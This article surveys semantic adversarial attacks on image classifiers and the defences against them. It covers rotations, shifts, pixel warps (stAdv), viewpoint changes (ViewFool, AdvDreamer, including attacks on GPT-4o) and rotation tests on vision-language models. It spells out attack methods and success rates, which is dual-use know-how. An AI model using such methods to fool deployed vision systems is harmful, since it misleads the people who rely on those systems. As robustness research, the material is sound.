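# Semantic adversarial attacks on image classifiers: rotations, warps and colour changes against certified and empirical defences

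## Norm-bounded defences and the changes they leave out

A semantic adversarial attack makes an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it in a way people readily accept, such as turning it a few degrees, warping it slightly or shifting its colours. An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list. The program receives a 32 × 32 colour image as 3,072 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel, usually from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). The network turns these numbers into one score per label and returns the label with the highest score. Researchers test mostly on MNIST (handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, greyscale), CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes).

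An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a model errs on it although a person would still give it the original label. The part about the person is hard to pin down. As Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, point out, an exact definition of "visually similar" would need a formal account of human perception, and nobody has one. So the field settled on a stand-in. Subtract the original image from the altered one, measure the size of the difference δ, and accept the altered image as similar if that size stays within a fixed limit ε. The measure is an ℓp norm, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) writes as

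‖δ‖p = (Σ |δi|^p)^(1/p),

with the sum running over all the numbers in the image.

The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the usual setting on CIFAR-10, therefore lets an attacker change every number in the image, but none by more than about 0.03. The denominator is 255 because image files store brightness in steps from 0 to 255. A change within such a limit is a norm-bounded perturbation, and the images that such changes can produce form the norm ball around the original.

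The limit is one half of a threat model, which specifies what changes an attacker may make and what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's design and weights, and can calculate how each pixel affects the scores. In the black-box setting, the attacker has neither, and must either send the network images and observe its outputs, or build the attack on a substitute network and hope it also works on the target.

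### Attacking and training inside the ball

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It works on the loss, a number that grows as the network's scores move away from the correct answer. The attacker starts at a random point in the ball, calculates for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss, and moves each value a small step α in the harmful direction. If the result has left the ball, the attacker moves it back to the nearest point inside, and then repeats the whole procedure:

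x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L) ],

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and Π is the step back into the ball.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned this attack into a way of training. Adversarial training, in their formulation, is a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

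Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and S for the set of allowed changes. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem, which PGD solves approximately. For the outer minimum, the trainer adjusts the weights so that even the worst allowed version of each training image gives a low loss. In practice the trainer runs PGD on each batch and then trains on the attacked copies.

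On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the resulting network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Its robust accuracy, the share still correct under attack, was 45.8% against a white-box attacker using 20 PGD steps. Black-box attacks lowered accuracy less. The network classified 64.2% of images correctly when the attack was made on a separately trained copy of it, and 86.0% when the attack was made on an ordinarily trained copy.

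*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) builds that trade-off into the training objective. It splits the error under attack into ordinary error and boundary error, which is the share of inputs that a model gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. Its method, TRADES, minimises the sum of two terms, one for error on unaltered images and one for the difference between the model's output on an image and on its worst neighbour in the ball. A parameter sets the balance between them.

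In the min-max formula, S need not be a norm ball. Mądry and colleagues chose the ℓ∞ ball as a workable approximation to visual similarity and identified better notions of similarity as a topic for later research. S could contain rotations instead, if some procedure can find the rotation with the highest loss.

Both methods are empirical defences, so the evidence for them is that attacks have failed. A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, as Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) show in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*. They ran PGD for 200 steps from ten random starts on an image of a handwritten eight without changing the network's label from "eight". An exhaustive search of the same norm ball then found a version that the network labelled "two".

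### Proofs by random noise

A certified defence proves, input by input, that no change within a stated set alters its prediction. One of the two kinds that matter for semantic attacks is randomized smoothing. It takes any classifier f and builds a new one, g, on top of it. To label an image x, the program adds random Gaussian noise to every pixel value, runs f on the result, repeats this many times with fresh noise, and returns the most frequent label:

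g(x) = the class c with the highest probability P(f(x + η) = c), where η is noise from N(0, σ²I).

The number σ is the strength of the noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the answer of g stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm smaller than

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

Here R is the certified radius, pA is the probability of the most frequent label under noise, pB is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Suppose σ = 0.5 and f assigns the most frequent label to 90% of noisy copies and the runner-up to 10%. Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so R ≈ 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

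The guarantee comes from finding the worst classifier f that still has the observed pA. With two classes, this classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change δ, which lowers the winning label's probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example above, a change of length 0.5 lowers the probability from 0.9 to about 0.61. At length 0.64 it reaches one half and the label can flip. The proof uses only these probabilities, so f can be a network of any size and design. They also can't guarantee a radius larger than R, because for any longer change, some classifier with the same probabilities would give a different smoothed answer.

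Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated a lower bound from 100,000 noisy copies of each image, accepting a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. The finite sample caps the radius at a little under 4σ, even if every copy receives the same label. A larger σ raises the cap but makes the images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, they reached a certified accuracy (the share of test images both classified correctly and proved safe) of 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1.0 and 12% at 3.0, choosing the best σ for each.

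Later work has mostly improved f and kept the formula. *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates* (Vo, Haq and colleagues, 2026) tests smoothing with three networks whose scores are averaged, and with a diffusion model that removes the noise before a large classifier labels the image. It reports that certification for images still concentrates on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ balls.

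### Proofs by interval arithmetic

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces sampling with calculation. If an attacker may move each pixel value by at most ε, then each value lies in a known interval from x − ε to x + ε. The method works out, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each number inside the network. Gowal and colleagues describe two rules that cover most networks:

- A layer of weighted sums takes the midpoints μ and half-widths r of the incoming intervals and gives new midpoints Wμ + b and new half-widths |W|r, where W holds the weights, |W| the same weights without their minus signs, and b the constant offsets.
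- A layer that applies a function which never falls, such as the common ReLU (negative numbers become zero, the rest stay as they are), applies that function to both ends of each interval.

At the output, the program compares the lower bound on the correct label's score with the upper bound on every other label's score. If the lower bound exceeds every upper bound, no attack within ε can succeed. Otherwise, the test is inconclusive, because the intervals may be too wide.

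Interval bounds are often too wide because the method treats every number as free to vary on its own. For example, if two units copy the same pixel value, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other, the true result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. In a deep network, this excess width accumulates. Gowal and colleagues addressed this by including the interval bounds in the training loss and raising ε slowly from zero, so that training favoured weights that give tight bounds. This cut the proved error rate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the previous best of 78.22% to 67.96%, a real advance, though it still left only about a third of the test images with a guarantee.

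*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which computes tighter bounds than IBP. CROWN encloses each unit's activation function between two straight lines, then substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until each output score has an upper and a lower bound that are linear in the original pixels. In the subtraction example, the shared pixel value cancels and the bound is exactly 0. CROWN is slower, taking about a minute on one processor core for a network of 10,000 neurons, while IBP takes roughly as long as two ordinary runs of the network. A later defence, CROWN-IBP, combines the two methods.

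All these certificates guarantee only that a prediction is constant within a ball, so the prediction can still be wrong. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) used this gap to obtain certificates for wrong labels.

### Large numbers, small differences

A semantic attack changes an image but keeps its meaning, whatever the size of the change in an ℓp norm. According to *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020), these changes usually have a large norm but very few parameters. A car rotated by 10° is still a car, and a single angle describes the whole rotation, just as a single number describes a shift in brightness. Smooth warps can need many more parameters, because they can move every pixel by a different amount. Having few parameters helps both attackers and defenders. An attacker can try a fine grid of angles, which would be impractical with 3,072 separate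 pixel values, and a defender who smooths over random angles or brightness levels has only a small space to cover.

An ordinary change in brightness can fall far outside the ball. Adding 0.1 to every number in a 32 × 32 colour image makes it slightly lighter, and nobody would relabel it. In the ℓ∞ norm the change is 0.1, or 25.5/255, more than three times the usual limit of 8/255. In the ℓ2 norm it is 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5. Ghiasi and colleagues found that randomized smoothing certified an average ℓ2 radius of 0.47 around unaltered CIFAR-10 images at σ = 0.5, and 0.78 at σ = 1. Even if all the noisy copies at σ = 1 agreed, the certified radius would be less than 4. The mismatch grows with image size, because the ℓ2 norm of a uniform change grows with the square root of the number of values. At 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet, the same brightening has an ℓ2 norm of about 38.8.

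Shifts can produce even larger distances. Suppose a pattern of vertical black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, moves sideways by one pixel and continues at the edge. Every black pixel turns white and every white pixel turns black, so every number in the image changes by 1. The ℓ∞ distance is 1 and the ℓ2 distance is √3072 ≈ 55.4, both the largest possible between two images of this size. A person still sees the same stripes. Photographs are smoother and change less when shifted, but their sharp edges and fine texture behave the same way.

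Enlarging the ball until it contains such changes would also let in changes that destroy or alter what the image shows. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who may move each value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. An ℓ2 ball of radius 5.5 around a CIFAR-10 image includes versions with ten pixels turned from black to white, enough to draw a short line across an object. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) notes that removing a few important edges can change what people see even when the ℓp distance is small. Because the norm can be large for harmless changes and small for harmful ones, no choice of ε separates the two.

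Some researchers have therefore replaced the norm with a learned measure. The best known is LPIPS, introduced in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018). It feeds both images through a trained network, normalises the activations in several layers, weights them, and adds up the squared differences. To test the idea, Zhang and colleagues showed people a small image patch with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to the original. An average person's choices matched the recorded choices 73.9% of the time, compared with 63.2% for ℓ2 distance. Distances from three standard classification networks, before any tuning on human answers, reached 67.0% to 68.9%, closing roughly a third to a half of the gap between ℓ2 distance and an average person.

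*Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) then defined a threat model that allows any change within a fixed LPIPS distance. But LPIPS is computed by a neural network, and *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that changes people cannot see often reverse which of two images such measures score as closer to a third.

### Outside the ball a model may still be right

A change outside the ball does not necessarily fool the model. A certificate with radius 0.64 does not cover a change of ℓ2 norm 5.5, but the model may well still classify the changed image correctly. For example, if a classifier first subtracts each picture's average brightness, a uniform brightening, however large its norm, does not alter the answer as long as no pixel value is clipped at the end of the scale.

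In tests on real networks, large brightness shifts did little harm in one case and much more in another. Li and colleagues shifted the brightness of MNIST digits by up to 0.5 in either direction, a change of up to 14 in the ℓ2 norm. An undefended network's accuracy fell only from 98.6% to 96.6%, even though the attacker searched for the worst shift. On CIFAR-10, a smaller shift of up to 0.4 cut an undefended network's accuracy from 88.6% to 42.6%, a contrast that the norms alone would not have suggested.

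Defended models can also resist changes they were not trained against. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, but it kept good accuracy under PGD attacks with an ℓ2 norm of 4.5, which is large enough that some of the altered digits could confuse a person. A stronger attack might have reduced accuracy further, so the result is an upper limit on the network's robustness. However, Engstrom and colleagues found that training against small pixel changes does not by itself protect a classifier from rotations and shifts.

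## Rotations, translations and smooth warps

An angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift describe any combination of rotating and sliding an image. In *Manitest*, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) looked for the smallest such transformation of each image that changed a classifier's label, so they needed a way to compare ten degrees of rotation with two pixels of shift. The direct ℓ2 distance between the original and transformed images is unsuitable because once a shape no longer overlaps its old position, moving it further doesn't increase the distance. They instead measured a transformation by the length of the shortest path of gradual changes from the original image to the transformed one, adding up the small ℓ2 changes along the way. Their algorithm searches outwards from the original image and stops at the first transformation that changes the label.

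Accuracy did not predict this tolerance well. On MNIST, a convolutional network (one that applies the same small filters at every position in the image) had a test error of 0.7% and scored 1.7 for shifts, while a classifier built on fixed, hand-designed filters had an error of 0.8% and scored 2.1. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a convolutional network lowered its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its tolerance considerably. Even so, a barely visible combination of rotation, shifting and resizing changed the three-layer network's answer for a typical image.

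### Three searches over angle and shift

Engstrom and colleagues, whose study first appeared in 2017 and then at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2019, turned the question round. They fixed a range of transformations and asked for how many images an attacker could find at least one that fools the network. With the centre of the image as the origin, a rotation by θ followed by a shift (δu, δv) moves the pixel at (u, v) to

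u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu
v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv.

A pixel ten places to the right of the centre, turned by 30° and shifted three pixels to the right, lands at (11.66, 5). There is no pixel at 11.66, so the program has to resample the picture. It usually works backwards. For each pixel of the new image it calculates the location (a, b) in the original from which that pixel came, and then mixes the four original pixels around that location. This is bilinear interpolation:

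new value = Σ x(q) · (1 − |a − uq|) · (1 − |b − vq|),

where the sum runs over the four neighbours q, x(q) is the brightness of neighbour q, and (uq, vq) is its position. If (a, b) is (10.3, 5.6), the neighbours at (10, 5), (11, 5), (10, 6) and (11, 6) get weights of 0.28, 0.12, 0.42 and 0.18. The weights change continuously with the angle, so an attacker can calculate how a slightly larger angle would affect the loss. The mixing also blurs the picture a little. The mismatch between an ideal rotation and its resampled version, called interpolation error, causes trouble later for anyone who wants to prove something about rotated images.

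Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30° in either direction and shifts of about 10% of the image size, which is 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 24 pixels on ImageNet images of 299 × 299. They searched this space in three ways:

- Gradient steps. The attacker starts from a random angle and shift and takes 200 steps of PGD, but on these three numbers instead of on the pixels.
- Grid search. The attacker tries 31 equally spaced angles with 5 shifts in each direction, 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 transformations in all, and succeeds if any of them fools the network.
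- Worst-of-k. The attacker draws k transformations at random and keeps the one on which the network does worst.

Only the gradient search needs the network's weights, while the other two methods need just its outputs. Worst-of-10 uses ten outputs per image.

The attacks targeted a small convolutional network for MNIST and two versions of ResNet, a widely used convolutional design, for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of test images that the ordinarily trained networks still classified correctly.

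| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random transformation | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| Gradient steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

A single random rotation and translation, with no attacker choosing it, lowered the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 percentage points. An attacker allowed 775 tries per image reduced it to almost zero.

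### Why gradients fail with three parameters

On CIFAR-10, 200 steps of gradient search (PGD) with full knowledge of the network left accuracy at 62.69%, no lower than a single random transformation did. Yet PGD is the standard attack in pixel space, where different random starts tend to reach similarly high losses.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss of individual images against angle and shift to see what went wrong. The plots for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet show many separate peaks, most of them low. An attacker who climbs from a random starting point stops at the nearest peak, usually without having fooled the network. The MNIST plots have fewer peaks but large flat areas, where the gradient gives no direction. The angles that fool a network also do not form one continuous range, so a network may misclassify an image at one angle but classify it correctly at a larger one.

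They suspect that the peaks are such an obstacle because there are so few parameters, and this seems right. A point in pixel space must be a peak in all 3,072 directions at once to trap gradient ascent, but with only an angle and two shifts to vary, it need only be a peak in three. Exhaustive search over so few parameters also takes little compute, so the attacker loses little by giving up on gradients.

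Random guessing works because the transformations that fool the network are often common. Most images have only a few in the grid, but for a sizeable minority they make up at least a fifth of it. If they make up a fifth, ten random draws will include at least one of them 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

Testing only with gradient-based attacks would have given a robust accuracy of 62.69% for a network whose accuracy fell to 2.80% under grid search. Even the grid result is only an upper limit on robust accuracy, because the grid's angles are 2° apart and a finer grid could find more failures between them.

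Rotations reduced accuracy more than shifts did. Under grid search, the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 24.71% with rotations alone and 66.17% with shifts alone. On MNIST, accuracy was 70.98% with rotations alone and 89.80% with shifts alone, but it fell to 26.02% when the two were combined.

Adversarial training against ℓ∞ pixel perturbations did not protect networks from rotations and translations. Under a grid search over both, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 6.02% accuracy. The MNIST network trained the same way had 1.20%, far less than the undefended one, and translations alone reduced its accuracy to 34.13%. Training that makes a network more robust within the norm ball can evidently make it more vulnerable to changes outside it.

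### Lost corners and black borders

Rotations and shifts fool the networks even when they crop nothing from the image. Normally these transformations push part of the picture out of the frame and leave gaps that are filled with black. Engstrom and colleagues placed each image on a larger black canvas, so that no transformation could push anything out of view, and trained new networks on these padded images. Grid search still cut accuracy to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and to 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet figure is half of what the network kept without the canvas.

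They also tried filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture's edge. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still had only 5.37% accuracy, and networks trained on rotated images did worse when the fill differed from the one used in training. Under a grid search, a network trained only with black gaps had 59.87% accuracy with black gaps and 40.55% with mirrored ones. Another trained with mirrored gaps had 53.95% with mirrored gaps and 41.46% with black. Each had adapted partly to rotation and partly to the fill. Alternating between the two fills during training gave 56.95% with black and 52.60% with mirrored, so most of this weakness is easy to remove once it is known.

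### Training on rotations, and voting

The obvious defence is data augmentation, or randomly rotating and shifting every training image. Engstrom and colleagues compared it with a version of Mądry and colleagues' min-max training in which the set S contains rotations and shifts. A full grid search at every training step would have taken hundreds of times as much computation, and gradients can't be used to find the worst case. They instead used worst-of-10, in which they drew ten transformations of each training image, ran the network on all of them, and trained on the one with the highest loss. This takes about six times as long as ordinary training.

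Their other defence changes how the network classifies an input, without changing training. It makes several copies of the input, rotates each by up to 15° and shifts it by up to 5%, and returns the label that most copies receive. This resembles randomized smoothing but provides no certificate.

The next table gives accuracy under grid search, in per cent.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
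|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |
| Random augmentation | 95.79 | 58.90 | 32.90 |
| Worst-of-10 training | 97.32 | 69.17 | 52.76 |
| Worst-of-10 training and voting | 96.95 | 77.33 | 56.45 |

Augmentation nearly solves the problem for digits but does almost nothing for ImageNet, where it also lowered accuracy on unaltered images by ten points. It did raise ImageNet accuracy on *random* rotations from 63.39% to 68.60%. But a network can improve on the average transformation and still misclassify most images at some angle, which is enough for an attacker. Worst-of-10 training targets those angles, and on ImageNet it did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images (76.14%). Training on a slightly wider range than the attacker may use, with rotations up to 40° and translations up to 13%, helped further on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Combined with voting, it gave the best results, 98.47% and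 81.52% respectively.

Voting can also reduce accuracy under attack. It did so for the ordinary MNIST network, from 26.02% to 18.80%, probably because the vote adds its own rotation to the attacker's. A digit turned 30° by the attacker may reach the network at 45°, and this network had never trained on turned digits. On CIFAR-10, voting raised the ordinary network's accuracy under attack to only 7.85%, while its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 92.62% to 80.37%. Voting helps most when the network already handles the transformations the vote introduces.

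Finally, Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with ℓ∞ noise. Accuracy fell by roughly the sum of the losses from each attack alone. The combined loss would have been smaller if the same fragile images had been failing under both attacks, so the two must largely exploit different weaknesses. Robust accuracy measured separately against noise or rotation therefore overstates how well a network would do against an attacker who can use both.

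### Moving every pixel by a different amount

The stAdv attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) gives each pixel its own small displacement, whereas a rotation moves all pixels according to one rule. The attack searches for a flow field f, which assigns each pixel in the new image an arrow (Δu, Δv) pointing to the place in the original where its brightness comes from. Bilinear interpolation computes the value there from the four surrounding pixels. The new brightness stays within the range of those four, so the result has none of the grain that pixel attacks leave.

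With a free choice of arrows, the attacker could scramble the picture completely. The objective therefore has two parts:

minimise over f: L_adv(x, f) + τ · L_flow(f).

The first term is the gap between the highest score among the other labels and the score of the label t that the attacker wants, and it stops falling at zero, when t has caught up. The second term is the smoothness penalty,

L_flow(f) = Σp Σq √( (Δup − Δuq)² + (Δvp − Δvq)² ),

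where p runs over all pixels and q over the neighbours of p. It charges the attacker whenever adjacent pixels move differently. If all the arrows are identical, every difference is zero and the penalty disappears, so stAdv can slide the whole picture for free. What it pays for is stretching, squeezing and tearing. The constant τ, 0.05 in the main experiments, sets the balance. Nothing in the formula caps the size of the warp, so stAdv has no counterpart to the fixed ε of a norm ball.

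Xiao and colleagues solved the problem with L-BFGS, an optimiser that uses successive gradients to estimate how the objective curves. Gradient-based search works well here, although it failed for rotations. One difference is that a warp has many more parameters. A 32 × 32 image has 2,048 displacement values, which give the search many more ways to avoid getting stuck at a poor local optimum.

The attack made undefended networks output the attacker's chosen label in at least 99.95% of cases on MNIST and in 98.84% to 99.56% on CIFAR-10. The largest displacements were along the edges of objects. In an ImageNet photograph of a mountain bike, nearly 90% of the movement was on the bike, although the picture contained other objects.

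To check whether people notice the warps, Xiao and colleagues showed 93 online participants an original image and its warped version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. The participants chose the warped version 47.01% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they could not tell the two apart. They did not name the object in the image, but a warp that people can hardly detect is unlikely to have changed what they would call it.

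Adversarial training against pixel noise gave partial protection at best against warped images. Xiao and colleagues tested networks trained with three versions of this defence, with ℓ∞ limits of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Warped images fooled these networks 28% to 50% of the time, while two standard pixel attacks succeeded at most 9% of the time on MNIST and 23% on CIFAR-10. However, the researchers appear to have made the warped images using undefended networks and then tested them on the defended ones, which would understate what an attacker with access to the defended network can do.

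*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) later tested stAdv on defended CIFAR-10 networks. The attack reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 0.9% on an undefended network, from 84.8% to 16.0% on one with ℓ∞ adversarial training, and from 84.4% to 26.6% on one trained with TRADES. It therefore succeeded on about 81% and 68% of the images that the two defended networks had classified correctly. Training on stAdv images did no better than TRADES, leaving 26.2% accuracy under attack. Adding a colour change to the warp lowers accuracy further on all four networks.

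A simple defence against the original attack is to blur each input by averaging blocks of 3 × 3 pixels. This restored the correct label for 59% to 80% of warped MNIST images and 45% to 50% of warped CIFAR-10 images. But when Xiao and colleagues treated the blur as the network's first layer and ran stAdv against the combined model, the attack's success rate returned to nearly 100%. *Generalizing Universal Adversarial Attacks Beyond Additive Perturbations* (2020) computes one flow field and applies it to all images, so an attacker does not need a new warp for each one.

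### Moving the camera

Rotations and warps rearrange an existing image, but moving the camera around an object hides some surfaces and reveals others. To search over viewpoints, an attacker therefore needs a way to generate an image of the object from any camera position.

*ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) used a neural radiance field (NeRF), a small network that stores one object or scene. Given a point in space and a viewing direction, the network returns a colour and a density. Each pixel's value is the sum of the colours along the line of sight through it, weighted by density. About 100 photographs from different positions are enough to train a NeRF. The attacker then controls six numbers, three for the camera's rotation and three for its position, within limits chosen to keep the object recognisable to people.

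A single bad viewpoint would be of little use in practice, because nobody can place a real camera exactly and the rendering differs a little from the real object. ViewFool therefore looks for a whole region of bad viewpoints:

maximise over p: average of L(f(R(v)), y) + λ · H(p).

Here p is a probability distribution over viewpoints v, R(v) is the rendered picture, f is the classifier and y is the correct label. H is the entropy of p, which grows as p spreads out, and λ is the weight given to H. Calculating gradients through the renderer would have taken more than 300 gigabytes of memory for a picture of 400 × 400 pixels. Dong and colleagues instead drew 50 viewpoints at a time, used only the classifier's outputs to measure the loss at each, and moved p towards those with the highest loss.

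The test used 100 computer models of everyday objects and two classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Viewpoints drawn from the learned distributions fooled the classifiers 89% and 82% of the time, respectively. Random viewpoints from the same range fooled them 54% and 48% of the time, more than half the rate for the learned distributions.

The effect carries over to real objects. Dong and colleagues filmed eight objects from viewpoints near the one the search had found and classified 100 frames of each video. ResNet-50 misclassified 81% to 100% of the frames for seven of the objects, including a school bus, a shoe and a keyboard. It correctly classified every frame of the eighth, an orange, which looks much the same from all sides.

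ImageNet-V is a test set built from the viewpoints that fooled ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers tested on it scored 70% to 80% on ordinary views of the same objects, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a large vision transformer. Networks with adversarial training or heavy augmentation also did poorly. The search for viewpoints had targeted only ResNet-50, so a direct attack on any of the other classifiers could have lowered its score further.

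Some failures of this kind are not adversarial examples. *Not all Views are Created Equal*, a 2024 analysis of nine large vision models, distinguishes uncommon viewpoints from accidental ones, such as a position from which the structure of a painting is hidden. A person might not recognise the painting from there either, so the original label is no longer clearly correct.

The first defence trained specifically against viewpoints came a year after ViewFool. *Towards Viewpoint Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023) found that training against ViewFool was slow and taught the network to resist only that attack, because a single bell-shaped distribution covers just one of the many regions of viewpoints that cause errors. The paper instead proposed VIAT, which keeps the min-max form but has the attacker supply a distribution of viewpoints for each object. The geometry is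 much simpler for flat objects such as road signs, so Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) could calculate the effect of camera motion exactly in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*. They found systematic weaknesses in some standard benchmark networks.

Later attacks no longer need a hundred photographs. *AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced AdvDreamer, which starts from one. It cuts out the main object, fills the hole in the background and builds a rough 3D version of the object. It then turns, moves or resizes this version and uses an image generator to put it back with suitable shadows. A separate model scores how natural the result looks, to stop the search from succeeding by producing unrealistic images.

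The targets were vision-language models, which handle pictures and text together. Two older ones, OpenCLIP and BLIP-2, performed 65% to 80% worse at recognising objects. GPT-4o performed close to 50% worse at describing pictures and answering questions about them. Some of that loss may come from flaws in the generated images that the naturalness score didn't reflect, though Ruan and colleagues also reproduced adversarial poses with physical objects.

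Changes of view have remained a problem since GPT-4o. *PROGRESSLM* (2026) tests how well vision-language models judge from a picture how far a task has advanced. It reports that most do substantially worse when the camera view differs from the one in the demonstration, with the largest drops in small and medium-sized models.

### Rotation tests on current models

The grid-search tables cover convolutional networks from 2017. Many image models today are vision transformers, which cut the picture into square patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers, attach a code for its position, and combine information across patches. According to *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026), the position codes make it hard to build a transformer whose internal representation rotates with the picture.

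Position codes cannot fully explain why rotation hurts performance. *What DINO saw* (2026) tests how well DINOv2, a large transformer trained on 142 million unlabelled images, outlines objects in photographs. A score of 1 means perfect overlap with the true outlines. DINOv2 scored 0.762 on upright pictures and 0.760 when they were shifted sideways and wrapped around to the other side, but only 0.456 after a quarter turn. A version without position codes fell by a similar amount, from 0.757 to 0.436. A quarter turn also rotates the contents of every patch, and removing the position codes does not prevent that.

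One defence is to turn the image upright before classifying it. The method in *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) uses large pre-trained models to select the most typical-looking of several candidate rotations. In one comparison with rotations in steps of 45°, accuracy on the rotated images was 72.1% with this method, 72% with ordinary augmentation and 73.2% with both. The method needs no retraining, but it hardly improves on augmentation, which is a much older defence.

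The most direct evidence on vision-language models comes from *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (Qiu, Meurer and colleagues, 2026), which tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and four versions of the open model Qwen. The researchers showed each model a picture together with a copy turned by 90°, 180° or 270° and asked it to name the object from a list of seven. All six models named every object in the photographs correctly, and they were right at least 94.5% of the time on sketches.

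That is far better than the 2017 results, but the test was also far easier. The upright picture was shown next to the rotated one, there were seven labels instead of ImageNet's 1,000, and nobody searched for the worst angle. The result shows that large rotations do not confuse these models when they have such help, but it is not a robust accuracy comparable to the old ImageNet network's 31.42%. The same study also compared the internal representations of upright and rotated characters in several image encoders, the parts that convert pictures into numbers. The representations stayed similar up to about 30°, the limit of the old grid search, and diverged beyond that. Similar representations make the same label likely, but an attacker could still find exceptions.

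Detecting the rotation itself is much harder for these models. When Qiu and colleagues asked whether rotating the first picture could produce the second, GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of photograph pairs and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 92.7%, but one Qwen model scored 50.25%, which is about chance, because it almost always answered no. On printed letters rotated by 10° to 90°, GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 74%, and it recognised only about half of the true matches. Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the share of true matches it recognised on all three scripts tested this way, from 34% to 85% on Malayalam characters, from 20% to 68% on the invented script Tengwar and from 8% to 73% on Braille. On Tengwar, however, it also began to accept a fifth of the false pairs.

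Two other papers from 2026 report similar results. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) reports 84.2% accuracy across nine open models at telling whether an object had rotated. The same models averaged 39.2% when asked to place the angle in one of three coarse ranges, compared with 33.3% for guessing and 88.9% for people. *Readable Yet Unpredictable* (2026) asked two Qwen models to predict how a line of text would read after a 180-degree rotation. They were right at most 2.05% of the time, and both scored zero when the prompt spelled out the rule for turning the characters.

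A model that cannot estimate an angle may still name the object correctly, so these errors are not misclassifications like those in the earlier attacks, but they do suggest how the models handle rotation. Qiu and colleagues read Gemini's written reasoning and found that it identified a familiar letter before confirming the rotation. For characters from an unfamiliar script, it had to compare strokes and curves, and it did worse. If recognition comes first, rotation is most likely to cause errors when the content is unfamiliar or sparse, as with symbols, sketches and rare scripts.

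## Changing all colours with one function

People classify objects far more by shape than by colour, which psychologists call the shape bias, so they still recognise a red car repainted blue as a car. *Semantic Adversarial Examples* (Hosseini and Poovendran, 2018) bases an attack on this bias. *Natural Color Fool* (2022), which describes a later colour attack, credits Hosseini and Poovendran with the first attack of this kind.

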